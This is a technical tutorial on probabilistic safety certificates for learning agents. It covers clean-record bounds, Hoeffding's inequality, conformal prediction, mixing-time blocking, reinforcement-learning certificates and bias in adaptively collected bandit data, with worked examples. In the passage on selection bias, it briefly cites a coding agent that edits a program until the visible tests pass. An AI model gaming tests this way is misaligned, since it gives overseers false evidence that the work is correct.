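# Probabilistic safety certificates for agents that learn from their own data

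## What a safety certificate promises and where it assumes independence

A probabilistic safety certificate is an upper bound on how often a policy causes harm, computed from a finite amount of data and with a stated chance of being wrong. A typical example is "With 95% confidence, this policy causes harm in at most 1% of uses." Surgeons, drug-safety reviewers and machine-learning researchers rely on statements of this form. The standard proofs assume that the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Data from an agent that learns from its own experience don't meet this assumption, because each observation depends on earlier ones and the agent changes what it will observe next whenever it changes its behaviour.

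A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Harm is whatever the user decides to count as harm. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a language model that makes a false claim in answer to a medical question, and a design program that proposes a protein that cannot be produced. In the simplest case, each use of the policy has a loss of 1 if it does harm and 0 otherwise. The policy's harm rate, p, is its average loss over the situations in which it is used.

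The risk level, α, is the largest harm rate the certificate allows, 1% in the example above. The failure probability, δ, is the maximum chance, over the random data, that the certificate is false, 5% in the example. A tester who repeated the whole exercise many times on fresh data would therefore issue a false certificate at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular policy has a 5% chance of being dangerous, because its harm rate is a fixed, though unknown, number.

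### A clean record

Suppose a tester runs a policy n times and sees no harm. The harm rate need not be zero, because a policy that rarely does harm will often get through n runs without any. Write p₁ for the harm rate in the first run, p₂ for the second, and so on. Then

P(no harm in n runs) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first equality uses independence, which is what allows the probabilities to be multiplied. The second uses the fixed distribution, which puts the same p in every factor. Now find the harm rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly δ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = δ gives

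p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the harm rate is above 1 − δ^(1/n), the probability of a clean record over n runs is below δ. So a tester who announces after every clean record that the harm rate is at most this bound makes a false announcement with probability below δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.30%. For a bound of 1% at the same δ, the tester needs 299 clean runs.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same bound for small medical trials, writing α for the failure probability δ. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients receive cisplatin with an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigator can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate under the combination is below 31%,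 and seven patients cannot support a stronger conclusion.

At 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Drug-safety reviewers use it too, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends it over rates calculated from spontaneous reports. The same review notes that the rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has, which is to be expected when someone reads an upper bound as an estimate.

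### Hoeffding's inequality

Many tests do turn up some harm, and some losses come in degrees. The standard tool for both cases is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it concerns independent random variables, each confined to a known range, and bounds the probability that their sum strays from its expected value by a given amount. For losses between 0 and 1 it implies

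P(true harm rate − observed harm rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points. A tester who saw 12 harmful runs in 1,000, an observed rate of 1.2%, could therefore certify a harm rate of at most 5.1%.

The proof matters here because most extensions to dependent data modify it. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) gives the usual proof, which uses the moment method. Let X be the number of harmless runs out of n, and let q = 1 − p be the chance that a run is harmless. Underestimating the chance of harm by at least t means observing X ≥ (q + t)n.

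1. Pick any λ > 0 and rewrite the event as e^(λX) ≥ e^(λ(q+t)n).
2. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. The probability is then at most E[e^(λX)] / e^(λ(q+t)n).
3. Split the mean E[e^(λX)] into a product of n separate means, one per run. This step uses independence.
4. Replace each of those means by the same expression, qe^λ + 1 − q, so that the product becomes an n-th power. This step uses the fixed distribution.
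5. Choose the λ that makes the result smallest, and simplify to exp(−2nt²).

The assumption in step 4 is less essential to the inequality than the one in step 3. MathWorld's statement requires only independence and known ranges, and allows each variable its own distribution. If the harm rate drifted during the test, the inequality would still bound the average rate over the test runs. The clean-record bound would also hold for the average rate, because the product (1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ) is never larger than it would be if every run had that rate. But a certificate is about future use, and applying the past average rate to the next run requires the distribution to stay the same.

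Hoeffding's inequality has to hold at every harm rate, including rates near 50%, where observed averages scatter most, so its margin is far too wide when harm is rare. If none of 1,000 runs is harmful, it gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the harm rate, while an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.30%. If 12 of the runs are harmful, the bounds are 5.1% and about 1.9%.

### Conformal prediction: an argument from ranks

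Conformal prediction provides a guarantee in a different way and under weaker assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. It fits a predictive model on one part of the data and uses the other part, the calibration data, only to measure how large the model's errors are.

A courier company uses software to predict delivery times. On nine deliveries not used to fit the software, the errors, sorted by size, were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 minutes. The company wants to quote a window that the next delivery has at most a 20% chance of missing, so α = 0.2 and the "harm" is a missed window. The rule selects the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 9, this is the eighth error, 9 minutes. If the software predicts 30 minutes, the company quotes a window of 21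 to 39 minutes.

We can see why this works by adding the next delivery's error to the list, which makes ten. If the ten errors were equally likely to have arrived in any order, the newest is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The delivery misses its window only if its error ranks ninth or tenth, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 10.

This argument requires only that the data points be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. No step multiplies probabilities, so the points need not be independent. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The argument also holds when the software predicts poorly, though the windows are then wide. But the calibration deliveries must stay out of the fitting. A model usually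 fits its own training data too closely, so errors measured on that data would be too small and the window too narrow.

The amount of calibration data limits how low the risk level α can be while the window stays finite. With nine deliveries and α = 5%, the rule requires the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so only an infinite window satisfies the guarantee. A finite window requires at least 19 calibration points at α = 5% and 99 at α = 1%.

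### Guarantees on average and guarantees for the data in hand

The courier's 20% is a marginal guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that such a guarantee averages over both the calibration set and the new case. But the company has only the nine deliveries it happened to record. If those nine went unusually smoothly, its window is too narrow and will stay too narrow for every later customer.

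For i.i.d. data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the share of future cases a split conformal threshold covers follows a Beta distribution as the calibration set varies. For the courier, this implies that 44% of possible sets of nine deliveries lead to a window that customers will miss more than 20% of the time. Other sets lead to windows that customers miss less often, so the average miss rate across all sets still meets the 20% target.

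A safety certificate as defined above gives a stronger, high-probability guarantee that the bound holds for all but a fraction δ of possible data sets. Split conformal prediction can also deliver this if the user aims for a stricter level than the one required. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits the result to Vovk, who proved it in 2012 with Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 calibration points, a user who wants 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10% would aim for 6.1% using Hoeffding's inequality, or about 8.5% using the exact Beta calculation.

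The table gives the minimum data needed to support each kind of statement when no harm occurs in the test. For the conformal column, that means setting the threshold at the largest calibration error.

| Risk level α | Marginal guarantee (split conformal) | 95% confidence, exact clean-record bound | 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

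The high-probability statement needs roughly three times as much data as the marginal one. It also needs the stronger i.i.d. assumption again, because exchangeability is not enough. If ten known delivery errors are written on cards and dealt in random order, the first nine cards determine the tenth, and therefore whether it falls inside the window. The chance of a miss given those nine cards is either 0 or 1, and the 20% holds only as an average over deals. For this reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume i.i.d. data throughout their treatment of high-probability coverage.

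Neither kind of guarantee rules out uneven risk. A window that fails 20% of the time overall may fail half the time for customers in the hills and almost never for those in town.

### How an agent's data break the proofs

Successive observations may depend on one another. Suppose a resident checks once a minute, through one dry day, whether the street is flooded, and collects 1,440 clean readings. The clean-record formula would certify with 95% confidence that the street floods at most 0.21% of the time. Yet the readings contain little more than one day's worth of evidence. If the street is dry at noon, it will almost certainly be dry at 12:01, so the probabilities do not multiply and the first equality in the proof fails. How much evidence such a record contains depends on the mixing time of the process, the number of steps after which its state barely depends on where it started. An agent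 moving through the world collects dependent data by default, because its position now depends on its position a moment ago.

The data may also come from policies other than the one being certified. Suppose a driver with ten years of accident-free trips around town takes a job driving at night on motorways. The old trips may be independent, but they bound p only for the old way of driving. A change in the data caused by a change in the agent's own policy is called a policy-induced shift. It breaks the fixed-distribution step, and more of the old data does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of p for the old policy. Theory about self-modifying agents often sets this problem aside. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) state their main guarantees for i.i.d. data from a fixed distribution, and warn that the guarantees may fail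 if the agent's choices depend on the validation data and no correction is made.

That warning concerns a subtler fault, using the same data to choose the policy and to certify it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains it with archers. A coach has each archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck, and the coach will send that archer. Each archer's shot was a fair sample of their skill, but because the coach selected the best shot, it tends to overstate the winner's skill.

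Choosing a policy by its test results can also make a certificate false. Suppose twenty candidate policies each have a harm rate just above 1%, and each gets its own 299 independent test runs. Each policy has about a 5% chance of a clean record, which is the error rate the certificate allows. The chance that at least one has a clean record is about 64%, and a developer who deploys that one holds a false certificate. Prinster and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that estimates the risk of every candidate and picks the most ambitious one that still looks safe, because this favours candidates whose risk was underestimated. If the chosen policy also acts differently from the one that gathered the data, the two problems combine into feedback covariate shift, a policy-induced shift whose direction depends on the earlier data.

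Data can lose its independence even if it is called a "test set". Seldin points out that if a developer dislikes the test result, tries another method and keeps whichever scores better, the developer has used the test set for selection, and the winner's score on it is biased. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass.

Choosing when to stop is also a form of selection. A policy that causes harm in 2% of its runs will take about 21,000 runs on average to produce 299 clean runs in a row. A tester who waits for that streak, discards everything before it and applies the formula will certify a harm rate of at most 1%. Some methods allow the next step to depend on earlier results. They replace independence with a weaker condition on martingale differences, which are random terms whose expected value is zero given everything that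 came before. The moment method also works for these terms.

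## One fixed policy observed on a single long run

The mildest case is an agent whose policy never changes and is the only one being certified. There is then no policy-induced shift or selection, so the only remaining problem is dependence between successive observations. This dependence alone can make a certificate based on a clean record false nine times in ten.

Suppose a delivery robot's camera sometimes fogs up, and a step counts as harmful exactly when the camera is foggy. The fog clears with probability 0.01 at each foggy step, so a foggy spell lasts 100 steps on average. Clear spells last 9,900 steps on average, so fog sets in with probability about 0.0001 at each clear step. Over the long run the camera is foggy 1% of the time, so the true harm rate is 1%.

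A tester starts watching at an arbitrary moment and records 1,000 steps. The chance of seeing no harm is

P(no harm in 1,000 steps) = 0.99 × (1 − 1/9,900)^999 ≈ 0.90.

The first factor is the chance that the camera is clear at the start, and the second is the chance that no fog sets in afterwards. A tester who treats the steps as independent will then certify that the harm rate is at most 0.30%, with 95% confidence. About 90% of testers who try this will issue this false certificate. If the steps were independent, a policy with a 1% harm rate would pass only about four times in 100,000.

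A clean run would have to last about 29,600 steps, the value of n at which 0.99 × (1 − 1/9,900)^(n−1) equals 0.05. If the steps were independent, 299 would be enough. The ratio is about 99, close to the average length of a foggy spell. A better proof cannot shorten the run, because the calculation is exact. Any rule that certifies a rate below 1% after fewer clean steps will be wrong about this robot more than 5% of the time.

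### Mixing time and the beta-mixing coefficient

The state of the robot's camera follows a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. If the camera is foggy now, the chance that it is foggy k steps later is 0.01 + 0.99λᵏ, where λ = 1 − 0.01 − 1/9,900 ≈ 0.99. The second term is the remaining effect of the starting state, which is multiplied by λ at each step.

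There are two common ways to measure this fading. One is the mixing time, which *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2025) defines as the smallest number of steps after which the distribution of the state is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation, whatever the starting state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the camera, the worst starting state is fog, and the distance 0.99λᵏ falls below 1/4 after 136 steps.

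Two observations one mixing time apart can still be dependent. One mixing time (136 steps) after a foggy step, the chance of fog is still 26%, compared with 1% in the long run. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) warn in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* that approximate independence typically takes several mixing times.

The beta-mixing coefficient β(k) measures what is left of the dependence after a gap of k steps. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, define it as

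β(k) = supₙ E[ sup_A |P(A | everything up to step n) − P(A)| ],

where A ranges over all events that concern only step n + k and later. To compute it, take one possible past, find the later event whose probability that past changes most, and note the size of the change. Then average over pasts. A process is beta-mixing if β(k) shrinks to zero as the gap grows.

For the camera, β(k) = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × λᵏ, or about 0.02λᵏ. The coefficient is small even at short gaps because the average gives foggy pasts a weight of only 1%. A stricter coefficient, φ(k), uses the worst past instead of averaging over pasts, and for the camera it equals 0.99λᵏ, which is 50 times β(k).

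### Blocking

Blocking turns a dependent record into one that an ordinary i.i.d. proof can handle. Mohri and Rostamizadeh credit the idea to Bernstein (1927) and take the inequality they use from Yu (1994).

1. Cut the run into μ blocks to keep, with a gap of at least b steps between each block and the next.
2. Discard the steps in the gaps.
3. Replace the kept blocks, on paper, by independent copies. Each copy has the same internal distribution as the original block but no connection with the other copies.
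4. Apply the i.i.d. bound to the copies, and add (μ − 1)β(b) to its failure probability.

The added term in step 4 comes from replacing the blocks one at a time. Making a block independent of everything before it changes the probability of any event by at most β(b). This is done μ − 1 times for μ blocks, so the total change is at most (μ − 1)β(b).

Suppose the tester now has 100,000 steps and keeps one in every 700, which leaves 143 points. Since β(700) is about 0.000016, the dependence adds 142 × 0.000016, or about 0.002, to the failure probability. To keep the total within 5%, the tester applies the clean-record formula with δ = 0.0477. If all 143 points are free of harm, the bound is 2.1%. The i.i.d. formula applied to 100,000 clean steps would give 0.003%, which is more than 300 times too low for this robot.

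A shorter gap keeps more points but leaves them more dependent on each other. A gap of 70 steps would leave 1,429 points, but their dependence would add about 14 to the bound on the failure probability, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The tester also has to decide which steps to keep before looking at the record, because trying several starting points and keeping a clean one is selecting on the data.

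Blocking wastes data even when the gap is well chosen. It needs about 200,000 steps to certify a 1% harm rate for this robot, while the exact calculation needs 29,600. This is because the tester throws away the steps between the kept ones, even though a long clean stretch among them is also evidence. However, blocking works for any process with a known bound on β, while the exact calculation works only for a two-state camera.

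When an agent looks at a window of recent observations, the data points kept need wider gaps between them, because neighbouring windows share data. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, give an example with about 18,000 data points and a window of 32 steps, in which they keep one point per block. Gaps based on the raw process alone would leave about 390 points, but allowing for the window reduces this to about 230.

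### How many observations a long run is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. Gahtan and Bronstein point out that it has no unique definition. The table shows how much the definition matters for the robot, comparing four published methods on the same 100,000 steps.

| Method | Calculation for the robot | Effective sample size |
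|---|---|---|
| Karagulyan and Alquier, pseudo-spectral gap | n × 0.0201 | 2,010 |
| Gahtan and Bronstein, autocorrelation | n × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) | 508 |
| One step in every 700 | n / 700 | 143 |
| Poudel, blocks with β(b) ≤ 1/n | n / 1,596 | 62 |

The pseudo-spectral gap in the first row equals 1 − λ² for this chain and is large when the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The last row follows Poudel (2026). *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* studies processes that switch between a calm and a crisis state, much like the camera.

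The autocorrelation figure is the easiest to interpret, because it means that an average over the 100,000 steps has the same variance as an average over 508 independent steps. By the same formula, the 1,000 steps in the first example were equivalent to about five independent steps. The figure of 2,010 is less favorable than it looks, because it belongs to a bound with larger constants. For one fixed policy, that bound gives a margin of about 12.5 percentage points on 100,000 steps. Hoeffding's inequality would give the same margin with about 100 independent observations.

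So a tester cannot use an effective sample size from one paper in a formula from another. For example, the variance calculation does not justify using 508 in the clean-record formula.

### When the policy was trained on the same run

A developer often trains a policy on a long run, freezes it, and wants to certify it from the same data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give bounds for this case that rely on the stability of the learning algorithm. An algorithm is β̂-stable if replacing one training point changes the learned policy's loss on any example by at most β̂. The hat distinguishes this number from the mixing coefficient. With m training points, β̂ is of order 1/m for several common regularised methods.

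The usual stability proof swaps a training point for a fresh one and notes that the expected loss stays the same. With dependent data this fails, because the neighbours of the old point carry information about it. Mohri and Rostamizadeh therefore remove b points around it as well. Stability limits how much the removal can change the trained policy, and the mixing coefficient limits the dependence that survives the gap. For beta-mixing data they obtain

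P(|R − R̂| ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε′²m / (2aβ̂m + (a + b)M)²) + (μ − 1)β(b).

Here R̂ is the average loss on the training data, R is the expected loss on new data, M is the largest possible loss, and a is the length of each kept block. The margin ε′ is ε − μbM/m − (2μb + a)β̂, where the first subtracted term accounts for the discarded points and the second for the effect of the data on the policy.

The last term is the blocking charge again, and shrinking it takes a lot of data when dependence fades slowly. If β(k) falls like 1/k², the margin shrinks only like m^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with four times as much for independent data. With Mohri and Rostamizadeh's block sizes, and ignoring constants, the charge stays above 5% until m exceeds about 4 × 10¹⁵. Part of the slow rate comes from a loose step in the proof, where the exponent contains m although a sum over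 μ blocks gives the larger m²/μ. When dependence fades exponentially, as it does for the camera, the blocking charge becomes small at moderate gaps.

The bound for φ-mixing data multiplies the margin by 1 + 2Σφ(k) instead of adding a term. This factor is about 195 for the camera, so for a policy fixed in advance and 100,000 steps, the margin is 84 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh also point out that earlier studies assumed the test points were independent of the training run, even when the task was to forecast the next value of a series. This matters for safety because the robot's next step is harmful with probability 0.99 if the run ends in fog, and 0.0001 if it ends in clear weather. A certificate for the long-run rate of 1% applies to use that begins well after the test has ended, or to an average over a long deployment, so it doesn't describe the next step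 in either case.

### Learning without mixing

For some learning problems, the loss of sample size comes from the proof, and a better proof avoids it. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that blocking with blocks of length k normally divides the sample size by k. This reduction would be correct if every data point appeared k times in a row, but most processes are less repetitive.

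The best-known exception is the identification of linear systems, where the state follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + noise and the learner estimates the matrix A from one trajectory. Let ρ be the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. As ρ approaches 1, disturbances take longer to fade, and the mixing time grows like 1/(1 − ρ). A proof by blocking would multiply the bound on the squared error by about this factor, which is 100 when ρ = 0.99. Simchowitz and co-authors showed in *Learning Without Mixing* (2018) that the factor is unnecessary. According to *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024), the error rate in the 2018 paper even improves as ρ approaches 1.

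In a slowly forgetting system, disturbances add up and push the state far from zero, so the learner sees the effect of A on large inputs. The noise at each step is new (a martingale difference), so the learner can average it out however persistent the states are. Proofs of this kind often use self-normalised bounds, which compare the accumulated noise with the accumulated signal.

The argument has a condition. Ziemann and colleagues note that for the square loss it needs a class of predictors that contains the true conditional average of the target. If no predictor in the class is correct, part of the "noise" is a systematic error that persists from step to step. They remove the condition for many classes by combining blocking with Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the losses as well as their range. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression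 with dependent data*, did the same earlier for linear regression. If separate blocks of length k are independent and each loss is at most 1 away from its mean, the margin is

2√(v ln(1/δ)/n) + 4k ln(1/δ)/(3n),

where v is the variance of a block's total divided by k. The block length multiplies only the second term, which shrinks like 1/n, while the first shrinks like 1/√n. After an initial period, which they call a burn-in, the second term hardly matters. With Hoeffding's inequality the factor k would stay in the main term for good.

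Results of this type now cover neural networks. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (Brown, 2026) proves that deep networks fitted to beta-mixing data whose dependence fades exponentially reach the best possible rate for learning smooth functions from i.i.d. data, up to logarithmic factors. The process need not start in its long-run distribution.

None of this helps certify that harm is rare. In linear regression the noise is new at each step even though the inputs persist, but in the robot's log the harm itself persists, so the data from a foggy spell are close to one point repeated a hundred times. This persistence increases the variance v, which would be 0.0099 for independent steps with a 1% harm rate but is about 1.7 for the robot with k = 700.

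The burn-in is also a problem. With 100,000 steps, δ = 0.05 and blocks of 700, the first term of the margin is 1.4 percentage points and the second is 2.8, even if we generously assume that adjacent blocks are independent. The second term stays larger until about 390,000 steps. A total margin of 4.2 points is of little use for showing that harm happens less than 1% of the time.

More fundamentally, 100,000 steps contain about ten foggy spells on average, and those spells are the only evidence about fog. As the exact calculation at the start of this section showed, a clean run must be about a hundred times longer than one with independent steps. Fast rates for average prediction error don't contradict this, because a predictor can have a small average error and still fail throughout a rare spell.

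### Two recent certificates for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Zitouni and colleagues certify its expected return, the total reward in an episode with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Their bound says how far the true return can fall below the observed one. For a policy fixed in advance and long episodes, the margin is approximately

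R_max × √(τ ln(√2/δ) / (T(1 − γ²))),

where τ is the mixing time, T is the number of episodes and R_max is the largest reward per step. If the policy depends on the data, the bound contains an additional term for how far training has moved it from a starting distribution over policies.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, 1,000 episodes and a mixing time of 100 steps, the return is at most 100 and the new bound's margin at 95% confidence is 4.1. But the dependence in this setting is only within episodes, so a tester could treat each episode's return as one independent observation and apply Hoeffding's inequality. That gives a margin of 3.9 without needing a mixing time. If the other values stay the same, the new bound is tighter only when the mixing time is below about 90 steps.

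Zitouni and colleagues tested their method on four simulated walking and running robots. On one of them, they fixed the assumed mixing time at values from 1, which assumes independence, to 1,000. Raising it from 1 to 1,000 widens the margin by a factor of about 32, other things being equal. They report that the certificates remained informative at the high end of this range. Certificates were tighter at the low end, but setting the mixing time too low makes the bound overconfident.

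*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate runs, M runs of T steps each, and applies Hoeffding's inequality across them. It aims to certify that a controller is stable, meaning that the expected squared distance from a target state goes to zero. It uses a Lyapunov function L, a non-negative, energy-like score that should fall as the system settles.

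For each step they take the change in L and add a small multiple, α₃, of the squared distance from the target, capped at c̄. (This α₃ has nothing to do with the risk level.) If the average over all steps and runs is at most −ε, and if T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), the controller is stable with a confidence of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂)²).

In this formula, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly a run approaches its long-run distribution. The constants are b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄, where α₂ is the largest ratio of L to the capped squared distance. The term with T accounts for the finite length of the runs, which adding more runs cannot correct. For example, if a tester started the foggy-camera robot in clear weather and stopped each run after 100 steps, the harm rate in the data would be 0.38% however many runs there were.

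Han and colleagues tried the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with M = 20, T = 250, ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and c̄ = 1,000. Their choice of L makes α₂ at least 0.01, so b₁ is at least 15. The length condition therefore requires runs of more than 150,000 steps whatever the value of γ, but their runs had 250 steps.

Longer runs would not fix this, because the theorem's two conditions contradict each other at every run length. The changes in L along a run add up to its final value minus its first. Since L lies between 0 and α₂c̄, its average fall per step is at most α₂c̄/T, and ε cannot be larger than that. But the length condition requires ε to be at least b₁T^γ/T, which is always larger than α₂c̄/T, so no data set can satisfy the theorem as stated. The simulated runs are still evidence for the controller, which brought the cart and pole to rest from the starting positions shown,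 while a standard method left them drifting and swinging.

### The mixing time is unknown

Every single-run bound in this section requires a number for how quickly the influence of past states fades, which testers rarely know. Karagulyan and Alquier describe the usual practice of assuming a limit, for example that the pseudo-spectral gap is above 0.1. If the true value is 0.05, the certificate is invalid, and if it is 0.9, the certificate is far too cautious.

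An error that makes the certificate too optimistic can easily go unnoticed. Suppose the robot's tester wrongly believes that a gap of 70 steps is enough and keeps one step in 70 from a run of 30,000. If none of the 429 kept points shows harm, the tester certifies a harm rate of at most 0.70%. About 11% of such runs will produce a false certificate, instead of the promised 5%.

The mixing time can sometimes be estimated from the run itself. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, gave the first method for computing an interval that contains the mixing time with a chosen probability, without prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. The method applies to chains that have finitely many states and are reversible, meaning that in the long run they look the same forwards and backwards. The interval narrows roughly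 in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the run.

Karagulyan and Alquier build on later work of this kind that does not assume reversibility. They replace the unknown pseudo-spectral gap in their bound with an estimate and add the estimate's failure probability to δ. In simulations with 4 to 100 states and up to 10,000 steps, the bound with the estimated gap was nearly as tight as the bound with the true gap whenever the bound with the true gap was informative. The results became unreliable when the gap was very small.

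So the reply works for chains that visit all their states often, but chains with rare hazards need much longer runs. Hsu and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on the chain, no method can estimate the mixing time to within a constant factor until the run has visited each state many times on average. The number of visits required grows with the relaxation time, which is closely related to the mixing time. The paper's extended version (2017) shows that a path of order 1/(π⋆γ⋆) steps is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where π⋆ is the long-run share of the rarest state and γ⋆ measures how fast the influence of past states fades. For the camera this is 9,900 steps, in which about one foggy spell is expected. If fog took up one step in a million and cleared at the same rate, it would be 100 million steps.

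The formal confidence statement can require much more data. In the version that Karagulyan and Alquier use, the bound on the chance of misjudging the camera's gap by half includes an exponential factor, which by itself takes almost 600 million steps to fall to 5%. For chains with infinitely many states, the rarest state's share is zero, so the method gives no bound. Karagulyan and Alquier get a result for such chains only by assuming a specific form for the process, such as each value being a fixed fraction of the last plus Gaussian noise.

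Zitouni and colleagues use a more practical estimate. They measure how quickly the correlation between rewards at different times decays, check it against other features of the state, and keep the largest value found so far. On the robot's clean run the harm signal is constant, so there is no correlation to measure. Other signals, such as the robot's position, may well lose their correlation with past values within a few dozen steps. The estimate would then be short and stable, but it would not account for the fog at all.

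A longer clean run doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose fog clears with probability 0.0001 per step instead of 0.01, and sets in with probability about 0.000001. The camera is still foggy 1% of the time, but about 90% of 100,000-step runs are clean. For any run length, there is a process like this, with a 1% harm rate, that nearly always produces a clean run. So no formula that uses only the length of the run and the absence of harm can give a valid small bound for every process.

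Poudel proves a similar limit for predictors trained only on calm data. The proof constructs two worlds that are identical in the calm state and differ in the crisis state. Calm data cannot distinguish the two worlds, so in at least one of them the predictor has an excess risk that more calm data will not reduce. The size of this risk depends on how likely a crisis is to begin and how different the crisis is.

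Poudel also tested the theory on 25 years of stock-index data. A penalty computed from the share of crisis periods that later occurred had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual gap between training and deployment error. Estimates made from the training period alone had no significant correlation with that gap. Poudel concludes that the method can explain a failure afterwards but cannot forecast one.

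A tester needs information from outside the run that limits how long a hazard can last. If the tester knows that fog clears with a probability of at least 0.01 per step, the exact calculation can be used, and 29,600 clean steps then support a harm rate of at most 1%. The tester might learn this from the physics of the lens, or from tests in which an engineer deliberately fogs the camera and times how long it takes to clear. Such tests are much quicker than waiting for fog, but they cover only the hazards that someone has thought of.

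## Bandit algorithms that choose which data to collect

An agent that learns by acting has to choose actions before it knows how good they are. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's outcome. Each action has a fixed average outcome, which the agent doesn't know. Examples include a clinical trial that assigns more patients to the treatment that has done better so far, and a website that learns which advertisement gets more clicks.

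The robot in the previous section produced dependent data because fog persisted from one step to the next. In a bandit problem, each use of an action (a "pull") gives an independent draw, but the data are still not i.i.d. because earlier outcomes determine which action the agent samples next and how often. This biases the averages and makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, but a small change to the usual proof restores a finite-sample guarantee.

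### Why abandoned actions look worse than they are

Take an action whose outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that its true average is 0. An agent tries it once, and tries it again only if the first outcome was +1. There are three possible records:

- −1, with probability 1/2. The agent gives up and the sample mean is −1.
- +1 and then +1, with probability 1/4. The sample mean is 1.
- +1 and then −1, with probability 1/4. The sample mean is 0.

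Suppose an action yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an agent takes it once, then a second time only if the first outcome was +1. The expected sample mean is ½(−1) + ¼(1) + ¼(0) = −¼, although the true mean is 0. The estimate is too low because a good first outcome is averaged with a second draw, while a bad one is not. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under many common bandit algorithms no action's sample mean is too high on average, and that it is too low on average whenever the action's own results affect how often the agent takes it.

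The total does not have this problem. Its expected value in the example is ½(−1) + ¼(2) + ¼(0) = 0, as it should be. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the expected total always equals the true mean times the expected number of pulls, N. From this they derive an exact formula for the bias of the sample mean:

bias = −Cov(sample mean, N) / E[N].

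In the example the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, which gives −0.25 again.

For harm rates, the bias has the opposite sign. If an action does harm with probability p and the agent retries it once, only if the first use was harmless, the expected estimate of its harm rate is p + p(1 − p)/2. A true rate of 1% is therefore estimated as about 1.5% on average. Because this error is on the cautious side, an operator might conclude that adaptive data are safe to use without correction.

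Adaptively collected data can overstate the risk of each action on average, yet understate the risk of an action chosen for its results. Suppose actions A and B each do harm 10% of the time. The agent tries each once, then gives a third trial to whichever did less harm, or to A if they tie. Formulas that Nie and colleagues give for this design imply that the observed harm rate averages 14.05% for A and 10.45% for B. But if a developer picks the action with the lower observed rate and reports that rate, the reported figure averages 1.45%, about a seventh of the true rate.

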